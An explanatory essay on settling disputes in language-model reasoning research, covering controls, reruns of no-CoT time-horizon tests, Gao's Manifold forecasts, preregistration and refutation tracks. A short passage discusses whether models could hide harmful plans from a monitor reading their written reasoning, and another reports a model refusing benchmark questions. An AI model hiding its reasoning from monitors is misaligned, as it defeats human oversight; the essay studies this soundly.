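Researchers could have prevented some of these contradictions with one more test before publishing. For example, if Apple's team had run an ordinary solver on its River Crossing puzzles, it would have found the impossible ones before counting them as failures by the models. Other remedies require rival researchers to work together or conferences to change their rules, and there is less evidence that these work.

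### Better experiments

An experiment on reasoning needs two kinds of control. One rules out shortcuts, because a model that uses them can answer correctly without reasoning. The other shows that a model can pass the test as the researchers have set it up. Without that control, wrong answers may be due to the setup rather than a lack of reasoning ability.

Balesni and colleagues used both. Invented facts ruled out memorized answers, and the models' success with written steps showed that they had learned the facts. But only the experiment with one invented and one real fact showed that a model could combine separately learned facts without written steps, and the paper's conclusion became much milder once it included that experiment. A control is most useful when it differs from the disputed test in only one respect. Adding one usually means adding one condition to an experiment, which takes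 far less work than a year of replies.

When two papers differ in several ways at once, it helps to vary those choices together in one experiment. Suppose one team reports that a small model fails on invented facts, and another reports that a large model succeeds on real ones. Readers can't tell whether the model or the facts made the difference, but testing both models on both kinds of fact could show them. Listing the combinations also reveals gaps, such as a real fact followed by an invented one, which Balesni's group never tried.

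The number of runs grows quickly. Five choices with three options each make 243 combinations, and ten random seeds for each would take 2,430 runs. Researchers therefore have to vary only the two or three choices that the disagreement is about. Armony's group did something like this for planning by giving the same tasks to several models in several prompt formats. It found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could score either 0% or 100% on the same Blocksworld tasks.

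Disputes about metrics are easier to settle when researchers publish every prompt, reply and setting, because critics can then rescore the replies without repeating the experiment. Schaeffer's group could rescore LaMDA's replies, but Ivanova's group had only total scores for *GSM-Symbolic*. Stanford's HELM project, which has compared language models since 2022, publishes its prompts and the models' replies.

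Storing the outputs costs little, but published questions can end up in the training data of later models. For one dataset, Greenblatt compromised by removing the questions from his public code but leaving in the program that generates them.

Shared data doesn't guarantee agreement either. In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams analysed the same football records to see whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. But anyone could trace the disagreement to the teams' choices of method.

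Rerunning old tests on each new model guards against outdated claims. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sorted tasks by how long they take people, then estimated the task length at which a model answers half correctly without written reasoning. This was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, and extending the trend gave about 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026 the researchers ran the tests on GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported that its time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

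The rerun also showed that old tests become less useful as models improve. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and too few tasks were long enough to find its limit. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the usual calculation gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave about 9 minutes. Astra is clearly better than GPT-5.5 at answering without written steps, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how the researchers account for the missing long tasks.

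### Forecasts and Gao's two questions

Committing to a forecast beforehand makes it harder to redefine success after seeing the result. Leo Gao forecast that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. In January 2023 he turned that forecast into two questions on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, mostly with play money.

The easier one, Manifold's *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, had a deadline of 2026. The model had to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. In the harder one, it had to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

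The rules for the easier question required a recognizable transformer to give the right answer without written steps at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable token. Gao ruled out training the model on similar combinations of facts or putting examples of them in the prompt, but allowed other kinds of prompt engineering. He also asked people not to post the answer, to keep it out of training data.

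One early commenter on Manifold asked GPT-4 the easier question five times, and it failed every time. Greenblatt later tested newer models on Gao's questions and on sets of similar ones. These are the results with repeated questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and filler tokens for Gemini 3 Pro, except that Opus needed no repeats for Gao's easier question:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
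| Gao's easier question | 128 of 128 | 128 of 128 |
| Similar questions | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Gao's harder question | 0 of 128 | about 80% |
| Similar harder questions | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Without filler tokens, Gemini got the harder question right only 20% of the time.

Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both questions should resolve as "yes". He had an interest in the outcome because he had bet 4,000 units of Manifold's play money on "yes" for the easier question, but most of the disagreement was about the rules.

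The first problem was that Gemini's results came from prompts with 20 examples, which Greenblatt used mainly to stop it from reasoning in writing. He acknowledged that Gao's rules probably didn't allow this. He later got Gemini to answer the harder question directly without examples by writing a longer opening for its reply. On the easier question, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 needed ten examples, but Opus 4.5 needed none, so the answer to that question can still be "yes" even if examples are banned.

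It is less clear whether one right answer is enough. The original rules mention only the answer to this question, or to a slightly different one if Gao suspected that a model had overfitted to it. But Gao wrote in the comments that he wanted a model to do about as well on similar questions as its knowledge and arithmetic would predict. A model that is 99% accurate at both should combine them correctly about 98% of the time. Gao would accept 96% but not 70%, and Opus 4.5 got about 85% on similar questions.

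Some of the conditions also became harder to meet with newer models. Under Greenblatt's prompt, Gemini always reasoned in writing at temperature 0, which would have invalidated the test. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that he used a temperature of 0.3 instead, discarded the replies that contained reasoning, and got the right answer to the harder question eight times out of eight. GPT-6 Astra doesn't let users set the temperature. Months after the deadline, the easier question was still unresolved, and traders put the chance of "yes" at 68%.

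Gao's forecast was still worth making, because it specified a test in 2023 that models failed then and passed later. The forecast would have been easier to judge with a larger set of hidden questions, a required accuracy and a deadline for the verdict.

Another Manifold forecast, *Will any language model trained without large number arithmetic be able to*, had a similar problem. It asked whether a model could generalize from small-number to large-number arithmetic by 2026. It resolved as "yes" in January 2026, after its creator ruled that written reasoning counted and after Claude Opus succeeded at arithmetic with 100-digit numbers. But this success is evidence of generalization only if the training data contained no such sums, which outsiders cannot check for Claude.

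### Preregistration

Researchers can publish their hypotheses, tests and methods of analysis before they collect any data. Readers would then notice if they switched to a metric, baseline or filter that gave a more striking result. The choice of filter made a large difference in *GSM-SEM*, for example.

Preregistration has a good record in other fields. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US health institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that journals had accepted based on the plan alone. These gaps are large, though other differences between the studies could explain part of them.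 For example, researchers may preregister riskier hypotheses.

NeurIPS hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but the practice hasn't become common in research on language models. Cheating is also easier than in medicine, where a trial takes years, because someone can test a language model in an afternoon and then "preregister" the result. Forecasts like Gao's avoid this by registering a test for models that don't exist yet.

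### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean, often with a neutral colleague to settle arguments. This makes it hard for the losing side to call the test unfair. If Lawsen had worked this way with Apple's team, they could have agreed in advance how to tell a shortened answer from a mistaken one.

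The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and used it on his own work. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that people's everyday happiness stops rising once they earn about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as the neutral party. They reported in 2023 that happiness levels off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people.

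The metric was part of the explanation. The questions in the 2010 study could identify unhappy people but could hardly distinguish degrees of happiness among the rest. Similarly, in the dispute over emergent abilities, an all-or-nothing score hid improvement in small models.

A larger project in consciousness science settled less. Supporters of two theories, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, agreed on what each theory predicted about brain activity, and the Cogitate Consortium tested the predictions on 256 people. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither side gave up its theory. After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The project did establish which predictions had failed, using tests that both sides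 had approved in advance.

Adversarial collaboration has also had little success with a broader disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about an AI catastrophe this century and people who weren't. After weeks of discussion, neither group had changed its estimates much. The method therefore seems to work best when the disagreement is about a particular measurement.

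Most disputes about reasoning in language models are narrow enough for the two sides to settle together, but they have usually answered each other in separate papers. *The Invisible Leash?* came closer to a collaboration, because some of the researchers behind ProRL co-wrote it.

### A conference track for refutations

Many critiques of published results appear only in blog posts, on social media or in papers that no conference has reviewed. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues propose that the main machine-learning conferences review and publish such work alongside ordinary papers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who co-wrote the proposal, had earlier written the "mirage" paper on emergent abilities.

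Some researchers argue that conferences have no good way to correct papers they have accepted. A journal can retract a paper or attach a correction, but a conference leaves this to the paper's authors. Reviewers have only a few weeks to find mistakes, and NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. Critiques also attract less attention than the work they criticize. One in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the original paper. In another case, a researcher discovered that a new training method had looked good only because its authors had poorly tuned the method they compared it with. He never wrote this up as a paper because he thought other researchers wouldn't value it.

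The proposed track would cover failed replications and also results that replicate but are presented misleadingly, as in many of the disputes about reasoning. Researchers could criticize their own papers, and those whose papers are criticized could take part in the review. The track would help most with corrections that come too late or that few people see, but it would not prevent the original mistakes.

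The proposed track would create more work for reviewers, who are already scarce, and people might use it to attack rivals. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their proposal is partly anecdotal, and several of their examples come from disputes in which they took part.

NeurIPS published the proposal in its position paper track and discussed it in a 2025 panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. As of late 2026, no major conference appears to have adopted it. One smaller precedent is a 2018 NeurIPS workshop, *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning*, which invited papers on problems in the field but warned against "settling scores or character attacks". Another is ICLR's track for blog posts about published research, where Ivanova's group published its statistical critique of *GSM-Symbolic*.

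### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

A careful, preregistered experiment can still mislead if its test doesn't measure the ability in the headline. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained in a 1955 paper. To check a planning benchmark, researchers would define planning and see whether the tasks cover that definition. They would then test whether the scores agree with other measures of planning and differ from measures of other abilities, such as reading long prompts.

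For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks did not clearly define what they were meant to measure, and only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Even a well-defined ability may need more than one score, as Huang's group found for planning.

Chan and colleagues list five studies of the network components behind reasoning, all of which examined only base models, and argue that researchers can't assume the findings apply to models trained to follow instructions. They compare testing base models for reasoning with asking a program trained to tell benign from malignant tumours to guess the patients' sex. If the program guessed less accurately for older patients, a program trained to recognize sex wouldn't necessarily have the same bias.

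The comparison exaggerates the difference, because predicting the next word of a textbook often requires the right answer, while classifying tumours rarely requires knowing a patient's sex. But researchers can test whether the findings carry over by repeating the experiment on both a base model and its instruction-following version.

Another approach is to test what people need to know directly, rather than testing for a general ability. Balesni and colleagues suggest this for AI oversight. Researchers can give an AI agent a realistic task, let a second model read its written reasoning, and see whether the second model catches misbehaviour, rather than inferring from two-hop questions whether a model could hide harmful plans. Such tests cost more and apply mainly to the arrangement tested, but their results need less interpretation.

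### Speed, closed models and quick experiments

The most obvious objection to careful procedures is that they are too slow for this field. The consciousness project took about seven years from its first planning meeting to its publication in *Nature*. The claim that language models can't plan was out of date in less than two years, so a project that long on GPT-4's planning abilities would have ended long after anyone needed the answer.

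The objection is weaker for questions about how models learn. The reversal curse has persisted in next-token models since 2023, so a two-year study of its causes would still have been useful. Most of the delay in consciousness science also came from recruiting people and scanning their brains, which tests of language models don't require. Running controls and publishing outputs adds only days of work to a paper.

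Closed models are a harder problem because their owners can withdraw them. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing programs. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. OpenAI restored access for researchers after complaints, but if it had refused, nobody could have repeated those experiments.

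The questions a model refuses can also change while its name stays the same. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which Claude Fable 5 refused some of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first score measures the two models together, and the second partly measures Anthropic's safeguards, which the company can adjust. Publishing the outputs would preserve a record of such a test but wouldn't let anyone repeat it. If researchers tested an open model alongside the closed one, others could at least repeat the open model's half of the comparison.

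Quick, informal experiments are also worth running. Within weeks of Apple's study, Lawsen's short comment pointed out that some of its puzzles were impossible to solve. Subramani's 24 questions gave an early sign that GPT-6 Astra was unusually good at combining facts. Requiring a registered plan for such work would mostly result in less of it. It would be enough to label it exploratory and keep the stricter procedures for general claims about what models can or can't do.

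### Reading two opposed headlines

Readers can't run the missing experiments, but they can often find out whether two headlines really conflict. Suppose two papers from spring 2026 about the same model are reported under the headlines "AI can plan a train journey" and "AI can't plan a train journey".

1. **Fill in what the headlines leave out.** The first paper used 50 journeys with one change of train and gave the model ten attempts at each. It found at least one correct route for 44 of them, or 88%. The second used 400 journeys with two changes, allowed one attempt and no written steps, and counted only complete routes. The model got 48 right, or 12%.

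2. **Ask whether both results could be true.** They could, because the second task is harder and the model had less help.

3. **Put the numbers on the same scale.** If every journey in the first paper was equally difficult and the attempts were independent, a score of 88% in ten attempts means about 19% in one. If the model always solved the same 44 journeys, it means 88% in one. The paper's raw outputs would show which is closer. With only 50 journeys, the 88% also has a margin of error of about nine points.

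4. **Look for misleading successes and failures.** If most of the journeys in the first paper changed at the same large station, the model could have guessed it. In the second paper, the ban on written steps may have caused the failures, so the reader should check whether the model also tried the same journeys with written steps.

5. **Check for corrections and newer models.** The reader should look for a later version of each paper, a published reply and a repeat of the test on a newer model.

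If the reader finds no corrections, and neither paper tested routes with two changes while letting the model write out its steps, the evidence supports a conclusion in two parts. Given ten attempts, this model could usually find a route with one change, and it seldom found a route with two changes when it had to answer immediately. The evidence doesn't show whether the model could plan routes with two changes if it could write out its steps.
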